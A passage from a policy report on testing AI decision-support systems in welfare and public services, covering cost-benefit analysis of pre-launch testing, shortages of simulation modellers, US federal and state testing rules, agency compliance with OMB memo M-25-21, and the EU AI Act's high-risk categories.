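| Smaller test: €100,000, one-month delay, catches 40% of faults | €400,000 | €260,000 | +€140,000 |

Delay matters as much as price here. The €500,000 test is worth running if it delays the launch by less than about five weeks. An agency could gain more from running it alongside other work, such as staff training, than from negotiating a lower price. Although the smaller test misses most faults, it does better than a full test that delays the launch by three months.

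An agency deciding whether to test a system should not assume the forecast savings in full, because a test helps establish whether they are real. Amsterdam's €2.4 million was a forecast for a system that proved no better than caseworkers in its pilot. If the city had counted three months of those savings as a cost of further testing, it would have been counting money the system was never likely to save.

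Tests can also reject good systems. If this test wrongly rejected 10% of sound systems, the chance of losing a useful one would be 8%. If that meant losing one year's savings, the expected cost would be €192,000, nearly all of the €200,000 gain in the case without delay.

No agency knows that its chance of a serious fault is 20%, but it can work out how high the chance must be for the test to pay for itself. With a three-month delay, the threshold is about 27%. A team that has built several similar systems without trouble might reasonably estimate that its own chance is lower, while a team with unrepresentative training data, as in Amsterdam, should probably assume it is higher.

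### What the sum leaves out

The calculation includes everyone's gains and losses, but an agency's budget includes only its own. If the agency would bear only €1 million of the €5 million harm, through refunds and appeals, the test is worth €140,000 to its budget. A finance department would then refuse to pay for the test even if testing caused no delay. Clients would bear the other €4 million, and they usually have no say in the decision.

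Some losses have no obvious price. In Amsterdam, an investigation could delay money that an applicant needed for rent or food, and people wrongly suspected may avoid asking for help again. Testing can also cause such losses if it delays a system that works. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. If that was a yearly figure and the system had worked, a three-month delay would have left up to about 31 of them facing debt collection.

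The Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, rejected this way of weighing the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A better test would not have answered the council, which objected to the experiment itself. De Koning, the pilot's manager, doubted that the whole council would have approved any version of Smart Check.

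Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could instead have used the money to hire more people to contact residents in person. The worked decision compares testing a system with launching it untested. It does not cover whether the agency should have started on the system at all, and by the time a test is due, the agency has already spent most of the money for building it.

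### Are caseworkers held to the same standard?

Agencies rarely test their existing process before letting it continue. After Smart Check failed, Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked the Pulitzer Center, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Some respondents to a public consultation on the EU's plans similarly said that regulators should judge an AI system's accuracy against that of people doing the same work.

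The objection has some force because Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers it had found to be biased. Chen says nobody had tried to correct their bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said returning to the old process was itself a decision.

Software still warrants heavier testing than a single caseworker, partly because it repeats any misreading of a rule in every affected case. Suppose each of ten caseworkers has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a rule, independently of the others, and a program that replaces them also has a 5% chance. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same. But the program has a 5% chance of getting every affected case wrong, while the chance that five or more of the caseworkers make the mistake is below 1 in 10,000.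 Real caseworkers are less independent than this because they share training and habits, and Amsterdam's data suggest its caseworkers also shared a bias. The real difference is therefore smaller than in the example, but it is still a reason for caution about a system that will handle every case.

Another reason is that people may find a program's decision harder to challenge. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, worried that officials could hide behind "digital walls". An applicant can ask a caseworker to explain a suspicion, though the caseworker may not give the real reason. But software gives the same answer to the same file, so it is much easier to test than a person.

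It is fairer to require that a system do better than the existing process on the outcomes that matter to clients than to require that it make no errors. Faults that could affect thousands of people at once should count for more. To apply this standard, an agency has to measure both the system and the existing process. Experts could review a random sample of caseworkers' decisions without knowing who or what made them. This would add to the cost of testing, but the agency would learn something useful even if it never launched the system.

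The worked example changes if the existing process also harms clients. Suppose caseworkers' errors cost clients €4 million a year and a sound system would halve that. A three-month delay then costs clients €500,000 in avoidable errors if the system is sound, or an expected €400,000 given the 20% chance that it isn't. Even someone who cares only about clients, not the agency's savings, would have to weigh that against the €700,000 of harm the test is expected to prevent.

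## Are there too few people who can design these simulations?

Public agencies struggle to hire data and AI staff, and there is good evidence of this in the UK. There is far less evidence on whether they lack people who can design a simulation study, because workforce figures usually group these people with software developers, business analysts and other digital staff. A study also needs people who know the programme and the law, and an agency can be short of those too.

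### The skills one study needs

A simulation of ARMMAN's phone calls takes at least five kinds of skill.

| Skill | Its use in the study | Can the charity buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programme knowledge | Deciding how much of a message a mother must hear to benefit | Hardly, because it comes from working in the programme |
| Causal inference (estimating what an action changes) | Estimating the effect of a call from records with few calls in them | Yes, from a university or a specialist firm |
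| Simulation modelling | Choosing the states and rival rules, and comparing the model with real data | Yes, but a buyer without the skill can't easily judge the work |
| Software | Writing and checking the code, and connecting it to the charity's records | Yes, and AI agents can now write much of the code |
| Law and ethics | Getting permission to use the records, and deciding which groups to compare | Legal advice, yes, but the charity has to make the ethical choices itself |

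People who know a programme well are usually busy running it, while those who can estimate causal effects and build simulators tend to work in universities or companies. A small charity also has too little work to employ a modeller full-time. If a study takes six months and the charity replaces its system every three years, the modeller would be busy for a sixth of the time. Hiring someone for each study is the sensible choice, but that person arrives knowing little about the programme.

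Even when each of these people does their own job well, some mistakes are hard to catch unless they talk to each other. In the earlier example, the team applied the effect of an answered call to every attempted call. A health worker knows that more than half of the calls fail, a statistician knows why that matters, and a programmer knows where the code uses the number.

Charities can sometimes get modelling help from volunteers. The OR Society, a British professional body for operational research (the use of mathematics to plan services), employs a manager for volunteer projects. Its *Impact Spring 2025* (2025) describes one of these projects, for Contact, a charity that supports families with disabled children.

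### What researchers say stops their projects

Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, asked why so many AI projects for social impact stall before live use. They interviewed 26 people over Zoom between March and August 2025, for about 43 minutes each. Most were academics, and 21 were in the US. The team recruited them by emailing people who had published at conferences and workshops on AI for social good, then some of those people's collaborators. Two researchers separately labelled the obstacles in the transcripts, then compared their labels.

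Finding a partner with the power to act could take years. One interviewee waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails. The team then found a partner at another hospital and applied for a grant within three months. In a wildlife project, a senior official liked the idea of using AI, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. Several interviewees relied on go-betweens, such as social work researchers who already knew the charities. One warned that relying on go-betweens makes the work harder for newcomers without such contacts.

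Staff time was a problem even when both sides were keen. One interviewee said a partner's employees "aren't getting paid for this", because the research was not part of their jobs. One of the paper's authors had worked with unpaid volunteers across a 12-hour time difference, and several of those projects eventually became unsustainable. Another team spent about half a year finding out what data its partner held. Months later, the partner realised it had never collected the data the project needed. A simulation study would have the same problem, since only the partner's staff can explain what the records mean.

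The interviewees also said that computer science students seldom learn econometrics, how to run field experiments or how to build an app. The paper does not list simulation modelling among these missing skills, perhaps because AI researchers already know how to build simulators or because the interviews covered projects in general. The paper is better evidence that partners' time and fieldwork skills are scarce than that simulation designers are.

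The interviewees were probably more successful than most. Of the 38 projects that Majumdar and colleagues list, including five of their own, 23 reached deployment, yet they cite a McKinsey estimate that 72% of such projects never leave research and development. They interviewed researchers rather than staff at the charities and agencies, who might explain the same failures differently. The interviews are useful for learning what can go wrong, but not how often each problem stops a project.

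### What the workforce figures cover

Around half of the roles advertised in the UK civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024, and 70% of departments reported difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills. Both figures come from a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, summarised in Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025). The first figure covers only advertised roles. The vacancy rate across all government digital and data jobs was 12% a year earlier, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Government Digital and Data workforce growing at record rate* (2023).

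The UK government wants digital staff to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030. In *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Ian Murray (2026) said their share rose from 4.9% to 5.2% between April and October 2025. He also gave a figure of 5.7% on a wider definition. If the share keeps rising at the same pace, the government would reach its target in late 2033, or about a year earlier on the wider definition. In a July 2026 letter to the committee about the plan to close the gap, Emran Mian, the top official in the science department, admits that the government does "not have clear AI demand forecasts" (Mian, 2026). The government therefore doesn't know how many AI specialists it needs, though it knows that it has trouble hiring.

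The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) finds that departments typically have poor information about their employees' skills and often plan by headcount and location instead. It lists data science, AI ethics and model assurance (checking that a model is fit for use) among the specialist skills the government will need. Model assurance is the closest of these to testing a decision-support system, but the report gives no figure for how many people can do it.

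It is possible to count the staff in a single specialism. Computer Weekly reports an earlier audit's finding that one in three government cyber security roles were vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. The Cabinet Office is now preparing a standard list of about 1,200 skills so that departments can record them consistently. If the list includes simulation modelling, the UK government may eventually be able to count the civil servants who can do it.

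The situation is even less clear in the US, where Langevin (2026) concludes in *Who Governs Government AI?*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, that it is now difficult to tell how much AI expertise remains in the government. Langevin reports that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025, but that total covers every occupation, so it does not measure lost technical skill. More relevantly, the government cut entire digital teams, including the General Services Administration's 18F and the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps. An earlier hiring drive had brought in at least 200 AI specialists and supporting staff, many of whom were still on probation and easy to dismiss.

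A newer US scheme, Tech Force, hires people early in their careers for two years. SAHELI took about two years from start to launch, so someone hired at the start of a similar project could leave just as live monitoring began.

The evidence about non-profits is mostly testimony. Zhao and colleagues say that non-profits may not have AI-trained staff, but they cite no survey or count. *A call to action*, a paper on HIV care in low- and middle-income countries, says that very few experts in these countries have training in mathematical modelling. It describes three grants that together trained six people from Kenya and Uganda, but this figure is not a count of the modellers working there.

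### Teaching hospital staff to build simulations

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried to build modelling skills among its own staff. The Health Service Modelling Associates (HSMA) programme began in April 2016 with six health service employees. Manzi, Chalk and colleagues explain in *A novel modelling and simulation capacity development initiative* that each spent one day a week for a year on a problem chosen with their employer, with help from a mentor at the University of Exeter.

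They learned discrete event simulation, in which a program simulates patients moving one by one through a service and queuing when no bed or doctor is free. A manager can then add a doctor to the model and see how the queues change. One project was about how many more patients would go home on weekdays if a specialist reviewed discharges over the weekend. Two of the six were about almost the same question of how a new clinical decision unit would affect waiting times in accident and emergency.

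The main difficulty was protecting the trainees' time from their ordinary work. PenARC's *Health Service Modelling Associates Programme (HSMA)* describes the current version, which lasts 15 months, with six months of training followed by a supported project. It is free and open to people who have never written code, but it takes about a day a week, so each trainee's employer gives up roughly 60 working days. A large hospital can spare that time more easily than a charity with five employees.

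Nearly 500 people from more than 100 organisations, including councils and charities, have taken part in the HSMA programme, according to PenARC's *HSMA Programme featured in Spring 2026 Impact Magazine* (2026). The best-described result comes from University College London Hospital, where a trainee's model helped managers compare changes to the urgent care department. The organisers say in PenARC's *What is HSMA?* that the hospital then changed the department's space and staff rotas, and that patients got treatment faster. Some NHS organisations have also set up their own modelling teams as a result of HSMA, according to the University of Exeter's *£330,000 awarded to innovative South West data modelling programme*.

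These are the organisers' own accounts, and they don't compare the hospital with similar ones that had no model. They are good evidence that ordinary staff can learn to build simulations that managers use, but weaker evidence of how much the simulations improved care.

HSMA graduates would need further training to test a system like SAHELI. A hospital already records when patients arrive and how long treatment takes, which are the main inputs to a queueing model. ARMMAN's simulator depends on how women would respond to a call that most of them never got, so its builder also needs to know causal inference. A few projects in the HSMA Programme's *HSMA Projects by Cohort* are closer to this work. One simulates what influences people's access to hospice care, including whether they accept it. Another is developing a tool to help a hospital pharmacy team prioritise patients, which is the kind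 of system someone might want to test in a simulator.

HSMA's history also offers some evidence of unmet demand for modellers in particular. The founders write in NHS-R Community's *The Health Service Modelling Associates (HSMA) Programme* that their small university team could do only so much, so they began teaching health workers to do the modelling themselves. According to PenCLAHRC's *Health Service Modelling Associates (HSMA) Programme*, 52 people applied for the second round and 26 got places. These applications show that people want to learn modelling, but they are not evidence that agencies have tried and failed to hire modellers.

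None of these sources documents an agency that had the data and money for a simulation study but could not find anyone to design it. Several such cases would be clear proof of a shortage. Without them, the shortage of simulation designers is plausible but mostly asserted, whereas the UK's difficulty in hiring digital staff is well documented. Part of the problem may also be that designers are unevenly distributed. ARMMAN has had at least three simulators, all from overlapping groups of researchers, while a charity without such contacts may struggle to get one.

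### Depending on vendors and universities

An agency without modelling skills may have to let the vendor test its own product. The vendor has a reason to choose favourable assumptions, and it can do so without being dishonest. In the earlier worked example, one optimistic probability made the system's advantage over an equal split of calls look seven times as large as it was. A buyer who doesn't know to ask where that probability came from will see only the inflated advantage.

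The National Audit Office warns that large technology companies often know much more than their government customers and negotiate better. An earlier report by the office, covered by DIGIT, found that the UK government's roughly 6,000 procurement staff lacked the digital skills for this work. Only 120 people in the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying agency, specialised in digital purchases.

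Checking a vendor's simulation takes less skill than building one. A manager who understands the basics can ask for the source of each probability and for a second run with pessimistic values. PenARC plans to run short workshops from spring 2027 for health service managers who don't code, to teach them what to ask about a model and how to interpret the results. An agency can also pay someone else to evaluate the system, as Allegheny County did.

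University partners usually have no product to sell, but they may not stay. One researcher told Majumdar and colleagues that charities expect academics to "just come and get a paper, and then you're gone". Another said that projects sometimes ended because the student working on them had graduated and nobody took over. One group gave wildlife organisations grants to hire people to maintain its system, but the organisations still could not keep it going. Training the partner's volunteers helped little more, because they also came and went.

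A simulator has to be updated as the programme it represents changes, and each new version of the AI system needs its own test. If the only person who understood the simulator has left, the agency has to pay for another or rely on a test of the old version. Some partnerships with researchers do last, such as ARMMAN's work on SAHELI, which ran for about five years.

### Will smaller agencies fall behind?

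Langevin argues that differences in staffing between agencies will lead to unequal protection for the public. In 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that leaves US federal agencies to design much of their own process for controlling high-impact AI, meaning systems that are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Well-funded agencies may manage this, but smaller ones may struggle to build the same safeguards, even though some of them run the tools that most affect people on low incomes.

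Her evidence is a comparison of four agencies' plans. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems and a detailed process for granting exceptions. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which is much smaller, was still working out its procedures. This fits the argument, but four agencies are too few to establish a pattern, and a written procedure does not show that anyone tested a system well. An unfinished procedure also matters less if the agency has no high-impact AI yet.

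Size and the recent staff cuts can't be the whole explanation either. Langevin cites a 2023 study that found nearly half of federal agencies had not published a required list of their AI systems, although they were evidently using machine learning, so compliance was already inconsistent before the guidance and staff departures of 2025.

Her forecast is still reasonable, because a small agency needs much the same skills as a large one to test a system but has fewer staff who might have them. Sharing a testing team would help small agencies more than hiring one specialist each, who might have little to do between projects and would leave a gap if they left. Each agency would still need someone who knows its programme well enough to tell the shared team when a model is wrong.

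## What testing does the United States require?

US federal agencies must test an AI system before they use it if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. The rule lets each agency choose the test and does not mention simulation. It does not apply to the states, counties and charities that deliver much of the country's welfare, food assistance and child protection. These organizations must instead follow older federal funding rules and a few state laws.

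### Which systems the federal rule covers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum applies to every department and agency in the executive branch, including independent regulators, and covers AI that an agency builds, buys or has someone else run on its behalf. Intelligence agencies are exempt from its testing duties, and it does not cover national security systems at all.

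Under memo M-25-21, no system is too simple to count as AI, but software that only follows rules written by people does not count. Australia's Robodebt scheme used that kind of rule, so a federal agency could launch the same scheme without doing any of the memo's tests. This gap is serious because a fixed rule can harm as many people as a trained model can.

The testing duty applies only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on someone's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, or on their access to things such as housing, jobs and government services. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

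OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several are common in the social sector, such as handling applications for benefits, deciding whether someone still qualifies, detecting benefit fraud and assessing patients' risks. An official can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, but must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

A system like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably be high-impact if a federal agency ran it, because Smart Check's score decided which applications went to an investigator. The closest federal counterpart to SAHELI is REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs programme. According to Langevin, its model identifies veterans at raised risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. REACH VET would also fall under the presumption that patient risk assessment is high-impact.

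The child-protection score in Colorado would be harder to classify. Teams did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that the score was never a principal basis for any decision. Yet the score seems to have reduced harm to children, and a tool that can reduce harm by informing staff can presumably also increase it. The "principal basis" test could therefore exempt a system because staff combine its output with other information, even if the system has large effects on people.

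### What an agency has to test

The requirement to test before deployment is two sentences long. The first requires agencies to develop tests and prepare risk-reduction plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and identify the benefits the agencies expect. The second requires agencies that cannot see a system's code, model or data, which is common when they buy from a vendor, to test it another way. For example, they can send it queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

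The memo refers to "expected real-world outcomes" but does not require agencies to simulate them. An agency could form an expectation about live use from a simulation study, a retrospective test or a shadow run. OMB sets no sample size, minimum accuracy or comparison group, so an agency could comply with a careful randomised trial or with a few hours of running old cases through the software, as long as someone signed for the result.

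The alternative tests for closed software can check how it scores cases, but not what staff will do with the scores. An agency buying a fraud detector could submit 200 pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's address and see whether the scores change. This would show how the software treats addresses, but not whether the claims it flags contain errors. To check that, the agency could send the vendor past claims and withhold the outcomes until it had the scores. In its advice on buying AI, OMB also tells agencies to make sure that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, because that would inflate the results.

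Before deployment, the agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. This is the right comparison, but "qualitative analysis" is enough to support it. Amsterdam measured how often its caseworkers made mistakes, but a US agency can meet the requirement without doing so.

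The assessment must include a summary of direct costs and expected savings. If agencies published these summaries, they would be a good source on what AI systems cost, although the summaries would not have to separate the cost of testing from that of other work. The public inventories of AI systems have no field for cost.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment, and their comments go to the official who must sign to accept the risk. The memo gives the reviewer no power to stop a launch, so the safeguard depends on the official taking the comments seriously. Robodebt went ahead despite warnings from government lawyers.

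The remaining practices mostly concern live use. Agencies must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, keep suitable human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. Oversight may be the hardest to sustain. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. M-25-21 also tells agencies to reuse existing assessments of AI performance, but GAO, Congress's audit office, found that four agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

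### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

An agency can run a live pilot without following the minimum practices, including the requirement to test. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must approve it. People must be able to opt in or out "when possible". The agency should still apply the practices where it can.

This can reverse the usual order, in which tests that could affect people come last. A federal agency could skip the kind of consequence-free check that revealed Smart Check's original bias and go straight to a pilot. The right to opt out would probably not protect welfare applicants either. A fraud check that people could decline would catch very little fraud, so an agency could reasonably say that opting out was not possible. OMB also does not define "limited" with a number.

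A chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system by finding, in writing, that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. The second ground is vague, but the published summaries at least let outsiders see how often agencies rely on it.

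Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all the practices for each high-impact use, and they must safely stop any use that does not comply. They also need a plan for suspending a system that performs badly. OMB can ask for evidence, but the memo does not provide for outside inspections. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly refused a benefit because of an untested system would have to sue under another law.

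### What changed from the 2024 memo

M-25-21 replaced a memo from the Biden administration, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both memos require testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a review by someone outside the development team, and both make the same allowance for closed software. The 2024 memo gave much more detail on what a test should show.

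| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Should match live use as closely as possible | Left to the agency |
| If tests don't show benefits and acceptable risks | The agency should not use the system | No rule tied to test results, but the agency must stop if it cannot properly reduce the risks |
| Live pilots | Encouraged as the final stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt from the minimum practices if limited |
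| Repeat tests | At least once a year and after major changes | On the agency's own schedule and after major changes |

The loss of the provision in the second row matters most. Under the 2024 memo, an agency was supposed to use test results to show that the system would work, and to drop the system if it could not. Under the current memo, an agency can launch a system despite disappointing test results if it records them and an official accepts the risk. The older provision was weaker than it looks because it used "should" rather than "must", but it did specify what to do after a failed test.

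The two grounds for a waiver have the same wording in both memos, although Langevin calls the current standard broader and more permissive than the one it replaced. The current memo loosens the requirements by adding a pilot exemption.

The 2024 memo's testing rules, which were in force in December 2024, do not mention simulation either. That month, Zhao and colleagues gave regulations as one reason for simulation studies. If they meant US federal rules, the closest requirement was to test in realistic conditions. The memo also encouraged agencies to finish testing with pilots and limited releases.

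### Who met the April 2026 deadline

Some agencies met the deadline, some reclassified their systems and some published nothing. The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the largest task. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The department retired four other uses or returned them to development, so the rules no longer applied to them.

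Smaller agencies had fewer high-impact uses but still left gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not completed. The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two. The Department of Labor had only one, a tool that removes personal details from documents, and said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements.

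The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed some uses from the high-impact category, which exempted those uses from the rules. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at one of its laboratories, and the EPA reclassified a records management system. These changes may well be correct, though they look suspicious so close to a deadline. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements.

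The departments of Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventory and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the shutdown was no excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year. FedScoop found only one waiver in use at the Department of Energy and few signs of any elsewhere. The Energy waiver covered a document search tool, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

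### How many systems have agencies tested?

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the Office of Management and Budget's combined file, counts how many of those 445 had each safeguard.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
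| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Most of the blanks may be legitimate, although AI Analytics treats them as agencies' failure to answer. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies have to answer these questions only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses, of which about 90 are deployed, so it alone could account for about 125 legitimate blanks.

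Of the 127 uses that have an answer on testing, agencies had finished testing 45, or 35%. They were still testing the other 82. Only deployed uses must answer, so agencies had probably put most of these 82 into use before they finished testing them.

The count may already be out of date because AI Analytics rebuilt it in August 2026 from the 2025 edition of the inventory, which may not include the changes agencies made around the April deadline. The total of 45 uses with finished tests is too low to include all 90 uses that Veterans Affairs has deployed, so either the combined file predates the department's update or many of the department's answers were "in progress".

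Using a different method, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found a similarly poor result, with more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacking some of the required information. It came out 12 days after the deadline, so it too may have missed some late updates. A missing answer also does not prove that nobody did the work. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, made this point about Veterans Affairs to FedScoop, though she said the lack of detail left her much less confident in the department.

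Even a complete inventory would contain little information about the quality of the tests. Agencies answer the testing question by choosing from a list, and there is no field for the kind of test they ran, the number of cases it included or the results. The records therefore don't show whether any of the 45 tests was a simulation study.

### How much depends on the classification

Agencies decide which of their own AI systems are high-impact, and their classifications vary widely. Veterans Affairs classified 59% of its 367 AI uses as high-impact. Health and Human Services, which reported more uses than any other agency, classified only 2 of its 447 that way. Much of its AI use may be office work or research, but that probably does not explain the whole gap, since both departments run large health programmes.

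In another 110 cases, agencies accepted that a use was on OMB's list but ruled it not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, as saying that many of these rulings relied on the "principal basis" test, which she called "extremely narrow". Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover almost every decision-support system, since these systems are meant to inform decisions. It would also cover many trivial ones, so agencies short of testers might spread their effort too thinly.

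Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test for more than half of the downgrades. Both memos contain that test, but in 2024 agencies had to report on AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is a broader category. The uses that lost the label include software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Decision-support systems are typically used to decide which cases staff look at first, and mistakes in that order can go unnoticed because staff may never look at the case ranked last.

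In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the government's hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions, including pre-employment screening, so the advice depends on treating "support" as less than a principal basis.

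The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, had reported no high-impact uses of AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general told it to classify such uses better. The agency may still turn out to have few of them.

Agencies are also still revising their records. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) has a new version dated 4 May, a month after the deadline. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), an advocacy group that reviewed the memo's first year, described that year as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". The inventories are clearer evidence of the gaps than of the progress.

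### Most social programmes fall outside the memo

M-25-21 binds federal agencies, and few of the systems described so far would belong to one. Counties run the child-protection tools in Colorado, Allegheny County and Northampton County. In most of the US, a state or county also decides who gets food assistance or cash welfare, often with federal money. Spending a federal grant does not make a state or a charity a federal agency.

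The federal government could attach testing conditions to its grants, but OMB has not required agencies to do so. In a footnote to its 2024 memo, OMB told agencies that they did not have to include the testing practices in their criteria for financial assistance, but encouraged them to consider it. The 2025 memo has no equivalent passage. A food bank or homeless shelter with a federal grant may therefore have no legal duty to test a system that ranks its clients, unless its funders or general laws, such as those on discrimination and privacy, require it.

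The federal inventory reflects this division of work. Of the 3,611 uses that AI Analytics counts, agencies labelled 56 as benefits processing, 150 as service delivery and 758 as science. Agencies left the label off many entries, so the true figures are higher, but the memo covers only a small part of the country's social sector.

### The older rule for food assistance systems

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes buy food. States use their own computer systems to decide who qualifies, and the federal government shares the cost of those systems. A federal regulation, 7 CFR 277.18, sets conditions for receiving that funding. Its testing rules are more than a decade old and apply whether or not a system uses AI.

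A state must give the federal Food and Nutrition Service a complete test plan before testing starts. The state then carries out user acceptance testing, in which the people who will use the system run cases through it and check that its answers are correct under federal law and state policies. The state sends the results to the service, which must agree before the system can move to a pilot.

The pilot uses the finished system on real cases in one part of the state. It normally lasts at least three months and has to continue until the system routinely handles the area's full caseload. The state evaluates the pilot and needs federal approval again before expanding the system. A state that goes ahead without approval risks losing the federal contribution.

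This rule is in some ways stricter than M-25-21. An outside body has to approve each step, and the pilot is compulsory and follows the other tests instead of replacing them. The state also has a financial reason to comply. But the rule suits software that applies fixed eligibility criteria, where a caseworker can look up the correct answer for each case. A test like this could have exposed the fault in Robodebt.

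A risk score is harder to check this way. If a system gives a household a 0.6 chance of an error in its claim, the tester can't check that figure against a manual. To find out whether the score helps, the state would need to test it on many cases with known outcomes and compare it with its caseworkers' judgments. User testing could confirm that the score appears on the right screen and that staff understand it, and a pilot could show how many investigations it generates. The need for federal approval also depends partly on the project's cost, so a cheap scoring tool might avoid the full procedure.

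### State laws on AI

A New York law that the governor signed in December 2024 would have required state agencies to assess automated decision systems before using them, including by testing for accuracy, fairness and bias. It would also have required meaningful human review in areas such as public assistance. Amendments in early 2025 removed most of these requirements and left narrower duties, mainly to disclose automated tools used in employment decisions and to keep an inventory of the state's AI systems. Residents can use the inventory to find out that a system exists, but the inventory requirement does not oblige anyone to test the system.

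Colorado's AI Act, also passed in 2024, covered private organisations as well. It applied to AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people, including those on housing, health care and essential government services. An organisation using such a system would have had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment describing how it measured the system's performance. "Substantial factor" is an easier test to meet than "principal basis", so a score like the one used by Colorado's child-protection teams would have been more likely to be covered.

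Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and continued to debate deeper changes, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to duties in late 2026. As passed, the Act exempted many organisations with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessment, unless they trained the system on their own data. A small charity that built a tool like SAHELI from its own call records would have lost the exemption, but one that bought a finished product and never trained it could have kept it.

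## What testing does the European Union require?

The EU's AI Act will require providers to test every high-risk AI system before launch, against pass marks they set in advance. It does not require simulation. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for welfare and other social programmes, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Which social programmes are high-risk

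Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and point 5(a) covers most welfare systems. It applies when a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses AI to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include software that ranks applicants for social housing or shares out scarce hours of home care.

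Software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is also on the list, so Smart Check would have been high-risk. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or refusal. Banks face lighter rules because the Act exempts software for detecting financial fraud from its rules on credit scoring, while point 5(a), which covers public benefits, has no such exception.

A system stays in the category even if a person makes the final decision. The "principal basis" argument available to US agencies would not remove a fraud detector from point 5(a).

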